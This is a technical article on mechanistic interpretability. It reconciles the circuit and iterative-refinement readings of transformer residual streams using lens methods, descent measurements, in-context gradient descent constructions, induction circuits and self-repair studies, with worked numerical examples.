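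With the tuned lens, the model's eventual choice was the top prediction at about 20% of positions at the start of the first phase, 35% at its end and about 56% in the middle phase. The logit lens found the eventual choice at about 1% of positions in the first phase, 3 to 10% in the middle phase and 30 to 50% in the last phase. Lombardo and colleagues suggest that the first phase writes several candidates into the stream, the middle phase raises one above the others, and the last phase rewrites it in a form that the unembedding can read. In the Qwen models, about nine of every ten layers added in deeper models went to the middle phase, compared with about six of every ten in the OLMo models. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, since they did not intervene on the models.

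The same models therefore converge gradually according to the tuned lens and late according to the logit lens. The tuned lens detects when a linear map can recover information about the output, while the logit lens detects when that information is in the form the unembedding uses. Anyone who claims that a model's layers converge on its output has to specify which of these they mean.

### Writes that point downhill

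The descent claim concerns the direction of each write. Let L(h) be the loss that results from decoding a stream h directly through the final normalisation and the unembedding. Its gradient, ∇L(h), is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If F_ℓ is the combined write of everything in layer ℓ, then for a small write

L(h_ℓ + F_ℓ) ≈ L(h_ℓ) + F_ℓ · ∇L(h_ℓ).

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope near h_ℓ. When the dot product is negative, the write points downhill. Applying the approximation at every layer gives

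L(h_final) ≈ L(h_0) + sum over all layers of F_ℓ · ∇L(h_ℓ).

Training lowers the left side, and one way to do this is to make the dot products negative. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) derives this result for ResNets and concludes that each block is encouraged to take a step of gradient descent on the representation. However, the argument supports only a claim about the sum of the dot products, so one layer can still move the representation in a direction that raises the loss if the other layers more than compensate.

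The approximation can also fail for large writes. If the loss is h² and h is 1, the gradient is 2. A write of −3 has a dot product of −6 with this gradient, so it points downhill, but it moves h to −2 and raises the loss from 1 to 4.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's write and the gradient of the loss in four kinds of ResNet trained on small images. A cosine of −1 would mean that the write points in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and 0 that it is perpendicular to the gradient. The average was negative for every block and generally more negative for later ones. In two of the designs, the first block's write was up to twice as long as the representation it was added to, and removing that block severely damaged the network's performance. The researchers concluded that early blocks learn new representations and later ones refine them. In a 110-layer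 network, the last blocks mainly corrected borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would have flipped the answer, but they also caused some increase in loss on images that the network already classified correctly.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B with about 16 million tokens of text. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, though its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. Almost all the measured values were below −0.0006, the 5th percentile for pairs of random vectors.

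### Which gradient, and how much descent?

The gradient could run from the stream either straight through the unembedding or through all the later layers as well. Belrose and colleagues define L as the final classifier followed by the loss, so their derivation uses the first option. They do not state how they computed the gradient in the experiment.

For one set of results, on blocks in the last stage, Jastrzębski and colleagues used the direct route, attaching the classifier right after each block. They don't specify the route for their main results, which cover every block. In ResNets whose dimensions change between stages, the classifier doesn't fit the earlier blocks, so the gradient there presumably ran through later blocks.

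The previous-token head shows why it matters which path the gradient takes. The head's write at "Dursley" may do nothing for the prediction decoded there, so its cosine with the direct gradient could be zero. Its cosine with the full gradient, which includes paths through the later layers, could still be negative, because the write lowers the loss at a later position through the induction head. A negative cosine with the direct gradient therefore shows that a write improves the decoded prediction, at least to a first approximation, while a negative cosine with the full gradient shows only that the write is useful in some way, which is just as true on the circuit reading.

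Even if the Pythia measurements used the direct gradient, there are three reasons to be careful with them:

- The vectors cover whole sequences. Each has 8,388,608 entries, which is 4,096 for each of 2,048 positions, so the 95% refers to sequences and not to single tokens. Adding up many positions makes a weak tendency look consistent. If the contributions from the positions were independent and normally distributed, the total would be negative for 95% of sequences even if fewer than 52% of the positions contributed a negative amount. Real positions are not independent, so the true share is probably higher, but the published figure doesn't reveal it.
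- Random vectors are an easy comparison. Streams in these models vary far more in a few dimensions than in the rest, as Belrose and colleagues found themselves. Two unrelated vectors from the same model could therefore have a larger cosine than two vectors of random noise. A stricter test would compare each write with the gradient from a different text.
- The alignment is small. With a cosine of 0.05, the part of the write that lies along the gradient accounts for 0.25% of the write's squared length. The other 99.75% is perpendicular to the gradient and, to a first approximation, does not affect this loss at all.

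The result supports the descent claim as worded, since the writes point slightly downhill on average, but it leaves most of each write unexplained.

### What interchangeability predicts

If nearby layers re-estimate the same quantity, removing one should make the estimate a little less accurate but leave the next layer with an input it can still use. Swapping two layers should do little harm if they are neighbours and more if they are further apart. Repeating a layer should improve the estimate or at least leave it intact. Several layers should also be able to share the same weights.

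These predictions are more demanding than those of the other two claims, because they concern what each layer can do outside its usual place. They can still hold for reasons other than refinement. Removing a layer may do little damage because the layer matters only for rare inputs, or because later components compensate for its absence, which the section on self-repair covers. Repeating a layer is a more direct test, because there is no obvious reason a second run would help if the layer does something that only needs doing once, such as moving information between positions.

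Early results from image networks were mixed. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a trained 110-layer ResNet for 20 extra steps. They had to scale down the block's output to stop the representation from growing uncontrollably. With that change, the loss on the training images fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010, and accuracy on about 51 borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but the overall loss on test images got worse.

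A network in which the later blocks of each stage shared weights also trained badly at first, but it improved when each repetition had its own normalisation settings. Its test error was then 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for an ordinary network with about the same number of parameters and 6.13% for the full network without sharing. Blocks with shared weights could therefore do much, but not all, of what separate blocks do.

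For transformers, the tuned lens provides indirect evidence. Belrose and colleagues applied lenses trained on one layer of Pythia 12B to other layers and found that the loss usually rose only modestly when the layers were close together. Neighbouring layers therefore represent information about the output in similar ways. This similarity would help a layer process the input its neighbour usually receives, but the two layers could still compute different things. A later section covers experiments that remove, reorder and repeat layers.

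### How much do convergence and descent exclude?

The final stream of a working language model gives a much better prediction than the embedding it started from. The changes in loss from layer to layer must add up to that improvement, so the average change is negative whatever the individual layers do. Convergence is similarly guaranteed, because the last stream decodes to the final output by definition.

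The two claims can rule out an uneven path. The convergence claim would be false for a network whose decoded predictions stayed poor until the last few layers. According to the logit lens, the Qwen and OLMo models come fairly close to this. The descent claim would be false for a network in which many layers only prepared information for later ones and did nothing to improve the decoded prediction. The Pythia result counts against this because the alignment appears at every layer, but the alignment is so small that a layer could show it while doing mostly preparatory work.

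A stronger version of the refinement reading would be that the stream's content in the middle layers is essentially an estimate of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues found content that does not fit this description. They developed the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to the stream at one layer affects the final stream at the same position and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. If J_ℓ is the resulting matrix, the lens decodes the stream as

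softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ)).

It uses the average effect of a direction on what the model writes, whereas the tuned lens learns whichever map best predicts the output.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", where the next token was "edly", the top reading was "orange" across a range of layers and switched to "edly" only in the last ones. When the model was told to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, "nine" appeared first and then "seven". Nine is a step in calculating seven rather than a rough version of it, and neither number is an estimate of "edly".

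Gurnee and colleagues' qualitative results held when they limited the Jacobian lens to effects on the current position, so its usual inclusion of later positions doesn't seem to explain why it finds such content. Another test showed that the directions the lens reads affect what the model writes. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens's reading was "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

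These results limit the refinement reading but do not refute it. The content the lens identifies accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the stream. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, Claude still interacted normally without this content but lost its higher-order functions. In most of the processing behind fluent text, then, layers could still be successively improving a next-token estimate. The clearest exceptions are tasks that require the model to keep something in mind or reason in several steps.

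A defender of the refinement reading could also widen the meaning of "estimate", but if it covers everything that could affect a later output, the refinement reading no longer excludes anything that the circuit reading describes. Greff and colleagues originally applied the term to features inside the network, and "orange" might be part of an estimate of what the model would say if asked what it was thinking about. But under that broad meaning, the previous-token head's information that "Mrs" came before "Dursley" would also be part of an estimate.

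## Can the same write be a specialised move and a step of refinement?

Yes. An induction head's write can come from a narrow job that depends on an earlier head, and the same write can bring the model's prediction closer to the right answer. The argument has four steps:

1. The model reads its output from a sum, the embedding plus every write.
2. One can decode a partial sum in the same way, so stopping after any write gives a prediction, though perhaps a poor one.
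3. A component may write only under narrow conditions. An induction head adds almost nothing unless the current token has appeared before.
4. When such a component does write, it adds one more term to the sum, and the prediction decoded after that term can be better than the one before it.

Under these steps, a write can count as an improvement even if the component that made it rarely acts or has a specialised job. The circuit reading covers what produced the write and which components use it, while the refinement reading covers how the write changes the estimate.

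A write can be both a specialised move and a step of refinement, but not every specialised write refines the estimate. Wang and colleagues found two late heads in GPT-2 small whose writes make the estimate worse by lowering the correct name's logit.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model knows only the tokens A, B and C, and has read "A B … A". The correct next token is B. At the last position, the stream so far decodes to logits of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so the probability of B is

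e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e²) = 2.72 / 11.11 = 0.245.

Three components then write in turn:

| Write | Logits for A, B, C | Probability of B | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0, 1, 2 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| Previous-token head writes at the earlier B | 0, 1, 2 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| Induction head adds 2.5 to B | 0, 3.5, 2 | 0.798 | 0.23 |
| MLP adds 0.5 to B and takes 1 from C | 0, 4, 1 | 0.936 | 0.07 |

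The previous-token head writes at a different position, so it leaves the prediction at the last position unchanged. The other two writes, from the induction head and the MLP, both point downhill on the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct token's entry. At the start this gradient is (0.090, −0.755, 0.665), and its dot product with the induction head's write, (0, 2.5, 0), is −1.89. After that write the gradient is much smaller, and its dot product with the MLP's write is −0.28.

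If we remove the previous-token head, the induction head no longer finds a match and writes nothing. Assuming the MLP still writes the same output, the final logits are 0, 1.5 and 1, and the probability of B falls from 0.936 to 0.547. The previous-token head therefore had a total effect of 2.5 on B's logit, although it had no direct effect on the prediction.

Someone who decoded only the last position would see no change when the previous-token head writes, then a jump when the induction head writes. The jump is a real improvement in the estimate, but they couldn't tell from the decoded predictions that it depended on the earlier write at another position. Nor could we tell from the circuit alone that C was ahead before the induction head wrote.

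The example also shows that how much a layer "refines" the prediction depends on whether we measure the change in logits or probabilities. The MLP's write changes the logits by the same amount in both runs. But it raises the probability of B by 0.138 when the induction head has already written and by 0.302 when it hasn't, because contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities.

### How jumps average into a smooth curve

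The prediction in this example improves in jumps, whereas published convergence curves are usually smooth. The two are compatible because the curves average over many prompts.

Imagine a model with 12 layers and 12 equally common kinds of prompt. For each kind, one layer contains the component that solves it, and that layer raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.9. The other 11 layers do nothing for that kind of prompt. If each kind has a different layer, the average probability after ℓ layers is

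0.1 + 0.8 · ℓ/12.

The average across prompts rises in a straight line from layer to layer. It is 0.5 after six layers, even though every prompt is at either 0.1 or 0.9. A second model in which every prompt improves by the same small amount at each layer would produce the same line. However, the standard deviation across prompts after six layers is 0.4 in the first model and zero in the second.

Averaging affects the descent claim too. Each layer in the first model lowers the average loss by 0.18 nats, although it does nothing on 11 out of 12 prompts. The descent test on Pythia summed over whole sequences, so a layer that helped at only one position in 12 could still have a negative cosine on almost every sequence. One would therefore expect the regularity that Belrose and colleagues found whether layers make rare, specialised writes or constant small corrections.

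Heads with narrow jobs can still make the prediction rise gradually on a single prompt, for example if eight of them in different layers each add 0.3 to the correct logit. A gradual rise therefore doesn't show that the heads are unspecialised.

### Which claims pull against each other?

The three-token example shows that six of the ten pairs formed by the five claims are compatible, because specialisation, dependence, convergence and descent can all be true of it at once. The only complication is that the descent claim is about whole layers, so the layer with the previous-token head would also need a component that improves some prediction directly. Nothing prevents it from having one.

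Interchangeability can also occur with specialisation, convergence or descent. In a hypothetical three-layer network, every layer halves the gap between B's current logit and 4, so the logit goes from 0 to 2, 3 and then 3.5. Each layer has an identifiable job, the prediction converges and every write lowers the loss. Swapping two layers changes nothing, and removing one leaves the final logit at 3 instead of 3.5.

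The remaining two, dependence and interchangeability, do conflict. If we swap the layers of the previous-token head and the induction head, the induction head reads the stream before the information it needs is there, and the probability of B again ends at 0.547.

How serious the conflict is depends on three things:

- **Distance.** If the previous-token head is in layer 2 and the induction head in layer 9, swapping layers 2 and 3 does no harm, because the write still arrives in time. Removing layer 2 does.
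- **Redundancy.** In the small model that Singh and colleagues studied, any of three previous-token heads could supply the strongest induction head, so losing one need not matter.
- **Frequency.** In the example, losing the previous-token head raises the loss by 0.54 nats. If only 2% of tokens need the circuit, the average loss rises by about 0.01 nats, which most researchers would call a small cost.

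A model's layers can therefore seem interchangeable on average text, even though some of its predictions depend entirely on one layer coming before another.

### A head that performs a step of optimisation

Some small trained models have layers that repeat one job. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) showed that a single attention head can carry out a step of gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a network's weights.

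Their task is regression. The context holds N examples (x_i, y_i), where y_i = w·x_i for some unknown w, and the model has to predict y for a new x. The usual method starts with a guess for w and measures its error,

L(w) = (1/2N) · Σ (w·x_i − y_i)².

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) · Σ (w·x_i − y_i)·x_i.

A transformer's weights stay fixed while it reads, but it can change the data in its stream instead. Subtracting Δw·x_i from every target y_i has the same effect on the error as adding Δw to w, because

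(w + Δw)·x_i − y_i = w·x_i − (y_i − Δw·x_i).

A head can make this subtraction if we leave out the softmax, so that the attention weight is just the dot product of query and key. Let the stream at position j hold x_j and y_j. The query and key both read x, which makes the attention weight x_i·x_j. The value reads the current error, w·x_i − y_i, and the output matrix multiplies by η/N. The head therefore writes

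(η/N) · Σ (w·x_i − y_i)·x_i·x_j = −Δw·x_j

into the y entry at position j, which is the required subtraction. At the new x, the y entry starts at zero and accumulates the negative of the prediction, so the model only has to flip the sign at the end.

Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a new x of 3. The true w is 2, so the answer is 6. With a starting guess of 0 and η/N = 0.1, the first layer changes w by 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1. The next layers do the same with whatever is left of the targets:

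| After layer | What is left of the targets | Implied w | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

Each layer halves the remaining error, so the prediction approaches 6. If we remove any one of the three layers, the model still reaches 4.5, so in this example a specialised head is also an interchangeable step of refinement.

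Even these layers communicate, though, because the later ones use what the earlier ones wrote at the examples to compute how much of the targets remains to be explained. Suppose we delete only what the first layer wrote at the two examples and keep what it wrote at the new x. The second layer then reads the full targets again and adds another 3, and the third adds 1.5. The prediction is now 7.5, and with more layers it would tend to 9. Removing a whole layer hides this dependence because it deletes both the layer's step at the new x and the record of that step at the examples.

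In this construction, the head follows the gradient of the error on the examples with respect to an implied w, while the descent claim is about the gradient of the model's own loss with respect to the stream. A step that fits the examples better usually improves the prediction for the new x, but can worsen it if the examples contain little information about that x.

### What trained models learned

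Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on random regression tasks with ten examples each. The trained layer performed as well as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate, and after a simple rescaling its weights matched the construction. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner with One Layer of Linear Self-Attention* (2023) later proved that weights of this form minimise such a layer's training loss on linear regression data.

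They also ran the trained layer repeatedly. With each write at full strength, the error soon grew out of control, but when they multiplied each write by 0.75, the loss fell steadily over 50 runs. The layer had learned a step that could be repeated, but only after its size was corrected, much like the last block of the ResNet that Jastrzębski and colleagues tested.

Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent. Their behaviour matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, so that the error falls at a more even rate in different directions. To match a five-layer model, von Oswald and colleagues had to give each step its own learning rate and transformation strength, so the layers did the same kind of work but with different settings.

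Language models differ from this set-up in several ways. With the usual softmax, a single head couldn't match gradient descent. Two heads came much closer, because the unwanted parts of their writes nearly cancelled. Adding LayerNorm also made the match worse. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) found that when positions can't attend to later ones, as in a language model, stacking the construction gives a biased algorithm, which should make less progress than the same number of ordinary gradient steps.

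### A copying layer before the first step

The construction assumes that x_i and y_i are already at the same position. In text, an input and its continuation are separate tokens, so the model first has to bring them together. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on sequences that alternated between x and y. During training, the first layer's output at each token came to depend on the neighbouring token, and the model's performance then jumped to the level of one gradient step. It didn't reach the level of two steps, which suggests that the first layer was copying and only the second was improving the prediction.

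This has the same structure as the induction circuit, but in reverse. The first layer in this model copied from the next token, which a model that reads from left to right cannot do.

According to the paper's abstract, induction heads could be understood as a special case of in-context gradient descent, but its introduction describes gradient descent as significantly different from the copying that induction heads do. A short calculation shows how both statements can be reasonable. Starting from w = 0, one gradient step gives w = (η/N) · Σ y_i·x_iᵀ. Let each x_i be a vector with a 1 for its token and 0 elsewhere, and let y_i represent the next token in the same way. When the current token, x_j, is A, the product x_i·x_j is 1 wherever A occurred earlier and 0 elsewhere, so the prediction is proportional to the number of times each token has followed A.

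An induction head computes something very similar, apart from the softmax. We can describe the same write as copying or as a gradient step for an extremely simple model. The gradient description adds more when several layers repeat the step, each using what is left over from the previous one. The two-layer experiment does not show this, and von Oswald and colleagues called its findings preliminary.

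### Do language models learn by gradient descent in context?

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made a bolder claim about GPT models trained on text. They proposed that a model given worked examples in its prompt behaves as if it had been fine-tuned on them, and they reported similarities between in-context learning and fine-tuning on real tasks. In their account, the language model itself is optimised, rather than a small regression model represented in its residual stream.

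Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that the existence of weights that perform gradient descent doesn't show that ordinary training finds them. They tested LLaMA-7B, which had learned from natural text, in two main ways:

- **Order.** Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues put eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, and the prompted model's output varied much more than that of a fine-tuned model. This was true even of optimisers that can be sensitive to order.
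- **Output.** They compared the ten most probable tokens after prompting with those after fine-tuning on the same examples. The overlap was smaller than between two prompted runs that used different orders.

They also argued that the construction needs query and key matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, while LLaMA's matrices are much less sparse. This is weaker evidence. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, doesn't change what the model does, so a rotated version of the construction would perform the same gradient step with few zeros.

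The evidence about order and output counts against an exact match with fine-tuning. It doesn't rule out an approximate match in some part of the network, and Shen and colleagues could not test every part. They called the equivalence an open hypothesis.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the earlier comparison with a randomly initialised model as a control. One measure was the cosine between the change in the attention layers' output caused by adding examples to the prompt and the change caused by fine-tuning on them. On a sentiment task, the trained model scored 0.05 and the random one 0.09. A model with random weights can't learn from examples, so a score that it matches is not evidence of a learned algorithm. The results were more mixed for changes in the attention patterns, where the trained model scored 0.31 on one task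 and the random one 0.05.

Deutch and colleagues noted that ordinary fine-tuning is a poor model of a single pass because the gradient for an early layer depends on all the layers after it. When the model processes a prompt, an early layer has no access to later ones. They therefore tried a version, close to the refinement reading, that decodes each layer's output directly through the unembedding and updates the layer to improve its own decoded prediction. Averaged over six tasks, the cosine for attention outputs rose from 0.10 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.17 with this version, which is a better fit but still a low similarity.

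Later theory has made the comparison more general without settling it. *Learning without training* (2025) treats the context as an implicit change to the weights of an MLP. Part of this is plain algebra. If W is a weight matrix, x its input without the context and δ what the context adds to that input, then

W·(x + δ) = (W + W·δ·xᵀ/|x|²)·x.

The equation holds for any δ, even one that doesn't help the prediction, so describing the context as a weight update doesn't show that the model is learning. The paper also proves that the update equals a full gradient step in one simplified setting, and presents this as an existence proof. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) checked an extended version on a five-layer transformer trained for regression, and left language models to future work.

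Even the results on regression are in dispute. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes experiments by Hill and colleagues in which transformers trained on least-squares regression failed when the distribution of prompts changed. This is good evidence against their computing the exact least-squares solution, which would work on any such data. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, because that also fails when the inputs change. If we double both inputs in the worked example, each step overshoots the right answer by the size of the error it was correcting, so the prediction keeps alternating between zero and twice the right answer.

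A transformer can also reach a good estimate without gradient descent. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced the additive writes in a two-layer model and found four sparse circuits. Each imitates a different Bayes predictor, which makes the best possible prediction under certain assumptions about the data. One of the four was an induction circuit, although most of its information passed through the first MLP, which induction doesn't require. It was correct to describe this circuit both as an induction circuit and as producing the best estimate.

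### A similar dispute about longer contexts

A related argument concerns how a model improves as it reads more text, rather than from layer to layer. *ICLR* ("In-Context Learning of Representations", 2025) introduced a task in which unrelated words occupy the points of a hidden graph, such as a square grid. The model reads a random walk, in which each word is a neighbour of the previous one on the graph, and has to predict a possible next word.

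Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rises sharply as it reads more of the walk. Averaging the stream over all occurrences of each word and plotting the averages in two dimensions produces a map of the grid. This could mean that the model has inferred the graph's structure and uses it to predict.

Critics replied in 2026 that induction circuits are enough. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so a model without any map that only recalls earlier pairs will predict correctly once it has seen enough of them.

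Previous-token heads could produce the map as a by-product. Take four words a, b, c and d on a ring, with embeddings that are all equally far apart, at a squared distance of 2. A previous-token head adds the preceding word, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, and assuming the head copies without changing anything, the vectors become

a + (b + d)/2, b + (a + c)/2, c + (b + d)/2, d + (a + c)/2.

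The squared distance between neighbours is now 1, while between opposite words it is still 2. These are the squared distances between the corners of a square with sides of length 1, so one round of copying has arranged the words in a ring. Head ablations in Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation. Removing the strongest induction heads lowered accuracy but left the map intact, while removing the strongest previous-token heads damaged both.

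Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that the model both infers the structure and copies pairs. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words, and found both shapes in the stream at once, in perpendicular sets of directions. They then ran the model on a ring prompt and replaced the stream at the last position with the one from a grid prompt that ended in the same word. Doing this in late layers moved the prediction almost completely to the grid's neighbours, including neighbours that had never appeared together in the ring prompt.

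Those pairs would almost certainly have appeared in the grid prompt, though, since the walk was 1,400 tokens long and the grid has only 24 connections. An induction head could have recalled them there and written the result to the stream before the researchers copied it. The experiment shows that the late stream determines the prediction, but not how the information got into the stream. Kowalyshyn and colleagues did not ablate individual heads, which they list as a next step. Their energy score should fall as neighbouring words move closer together, but on the ring it rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew.

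Their steering experiment is harder to explain as copying a finished answer. They took the average difference between grid and ring prompts at one layer and added it to new ring prompts. This recovered about 45% of the difference in preference between the two graphs, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. The stream therefore seems to contain some general information about which graph is in use, although steering worked much less well for pairs the prompt had not shown.

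In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters could use the map for anything else. The models continued a walk reliably when they could do so immediately. They did much worse when the walk was in a user's message and they had to make the prediction in their reply, even though the map was just as accurate in both cases.

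Lepori and colleagues also gave the models examples of a rule such as "move two steps down the grid". On the small grid, accuracy was about 40% at best, compared with over 75% for some models when the prompt listed every word's coordinates. The models therefore mostly did not use the map in these tasks, as one would expect if it were a by-product. The map could still help them predict the next word.

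In both disputes, performance improves as layers or context accumulate, and an organised structure appears in the stream. Neither observation is enough to identify the mechanism, because simple copying can produce both.

### Is the reconciliation too cheap to be false?

If every helpful write counts as refinement, and every component that does something counts as specialised, then both readings are true of any working transformer and reconciling them teaches us nothing. This is a correct objection to the bare claim that the two readings are compatible, because that claim is about what additions can do and no experiment could refute it.

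Experiments can still refute any of the five separate claims about a particular model. Deutch and colleagues used a control that is a useful standard for these experiments. If a network with random weights also passes a test, passing it is not evidence for either reading.

The combined account also predicts results that neither reading predicts alone. In the three-token example, removing a write with no direct effect should lower B's logit by 2.5, but only in texts where A has appeared before. The refinement reading gives no reason to expect a large effect from a write that didn't change the estimate. The circuit reading predicts the loss of the induction head's write, but not that the decoded prediction was C until that write was added.

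The two descriptions are compatible, but that doesn't tell us how much of a model's improvement from the first layer to the last depends on particular earlier writes. It could be almost none or nearly all. Ablation is the obvious way to measure this. But the three-token example assumed that the MLP would write the same thing after the previous-token head was removed, and in a real model later components often change what they write.

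## What do later components do when a specialised head is removed?

Later components often compensate for part of the removed head's effect. When researchers ablate an attention head that raises the correct token's logit, some of the later heads and MLP neurons change their outputs, and the logit falls by less than the head had contributed. Researchers call this self-repair. It means an ablation can understate what a component normally does. Some researchers also see it as evidence for gradual refinement.

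### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found self-repair in 2022 while checking their account of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. In this account, the three name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 keep the name movers from attending to "John" by writing which name occurred twice and where it first appeared. Ablating all three name movers reduced the average logit difference between the two names by only 5%, although the account implied that this would remove most of the model's preference for "Mary".

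Path patching in the ablated model showed that other heads were now writing the correct name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the strongest direct effects and called them backup name movers. When the name movers are intact, four of these eight heads look much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one mostly copies "John", and one seems to copy the subject of a clause.

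Backup heads are easy to miss because a circuit can match the model's normal performance without them. Wang and colleagues' full circuit of 26 heads came within 13% of the model's logit difference, while a smaller circuit, without the backups or the two heads that push against the correct name, came within about 3%. They therefore also removed the same heads from a circuit and from the model and compared the results. In this test, the smaller circuit did much worse than the model. The full circuit was also incomplete, since a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap between the circuit and the model of up to 87% of the original logit difference.

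Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step, which favours weights that still work when some parts are missing.

### The Hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it. They gave a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. At the last position, they replaced the whole output of one attention layer with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. They then measured every later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer and compared it with that effect in the original run.

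In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They also found that late MLP layers often lower the logit of the model's top answer, but lower it less when an attention layer that promotes this answer is ablated. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

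Attention layers did more of the compensating after early ablations, and MLP layers did more after late ones. Compensation followed the lost direct effect most closely for ablations of layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of that compensation came from MLPs that stopped lowering the answer's logit, rather than from heads in other attention layers taking over.

This ability is puzzling, since nobody removes a model's attention layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training occasionally breaks parts of a network by accident, which would favour robust weights, as dropout does.

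### Heads that suppress copying

The two heads that push against the correct name in GPT-2 small turned out to be an important source of repair. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
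2. The head's query reads this prediction from the stream, and the head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more probable.

Few components have evidence of specialisation as strong as this head's. McDougall and colleagues checked the last two steps in the weights. When the query held a token's unembedding vector, the head's attention score was highest for that same token in 95.72% of the vocabulary. When the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 84.70% of cases. When they then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

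Copy suppression leads to repair because the head only suppresses what other components have predicted. Ablating the name movers removes the prediction of "Mary", so there is less to suppress, and the two suppressing heads stop pulling the logit down. Together they accounted for 39% of the repair after this ablation. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which respond in the opposite way:

| Type of head | Attention to "Mary" when name movers write it | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
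|---|---|---|
| Copy-suppressing | Rises | Lowers its logit |
| Backup | Falls | Raises its logit |

Without the name movers, copy-suppressing heads attend less to "Mary" and backup heads attend more, and both changes favour "Mary".

### Measuring repair one head at a time

These experiments used narrow tasks, and the Chinchilla experiment ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several models on the kind of text the models had learned from. They defined

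self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. A resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which adds about 0, so the head's direct effect changes by −0.5. If the final logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed repair on average. It was usually incomplete, so ablation still lowered the logit somewhat. Repair also varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens there was hardly any, and on others it exceeded the direct effect, so the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token did not clearly predict the effect of ablation there. A single figure for late heads,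 such as 70% repair, would therefore be wrong for most heads and most tokens.

Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair will seldom hide an important component from researchers who use ablation to find circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. The risk of missing one is greater on narrow tasks, where repair can be almost complete, as it was for the name movers.

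### Repair from normalisation

In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed repair. Since attention and MLP run in parallel in this model, no head or MLP comes after these heads, and only the final normalisation can respond to the ablation. If S is the number by which it divides the stream before the ablation, S′ the number afterwards and ΔDE the change in the head's direct effect, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

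Removing a head usually reduces the layer normalisation scale, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream. Layer normalisation divides every other contribution by this smaller scale, so those contributions grow.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.03. The first term is 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 and the second is 1.03 × (−0.5) = −0.515, so the logit falls by 0.215. The repair is 0.5 − 0.215 = 0.285, almost as much as in the previous example, although no other component has changed what it writes to the residual stream.

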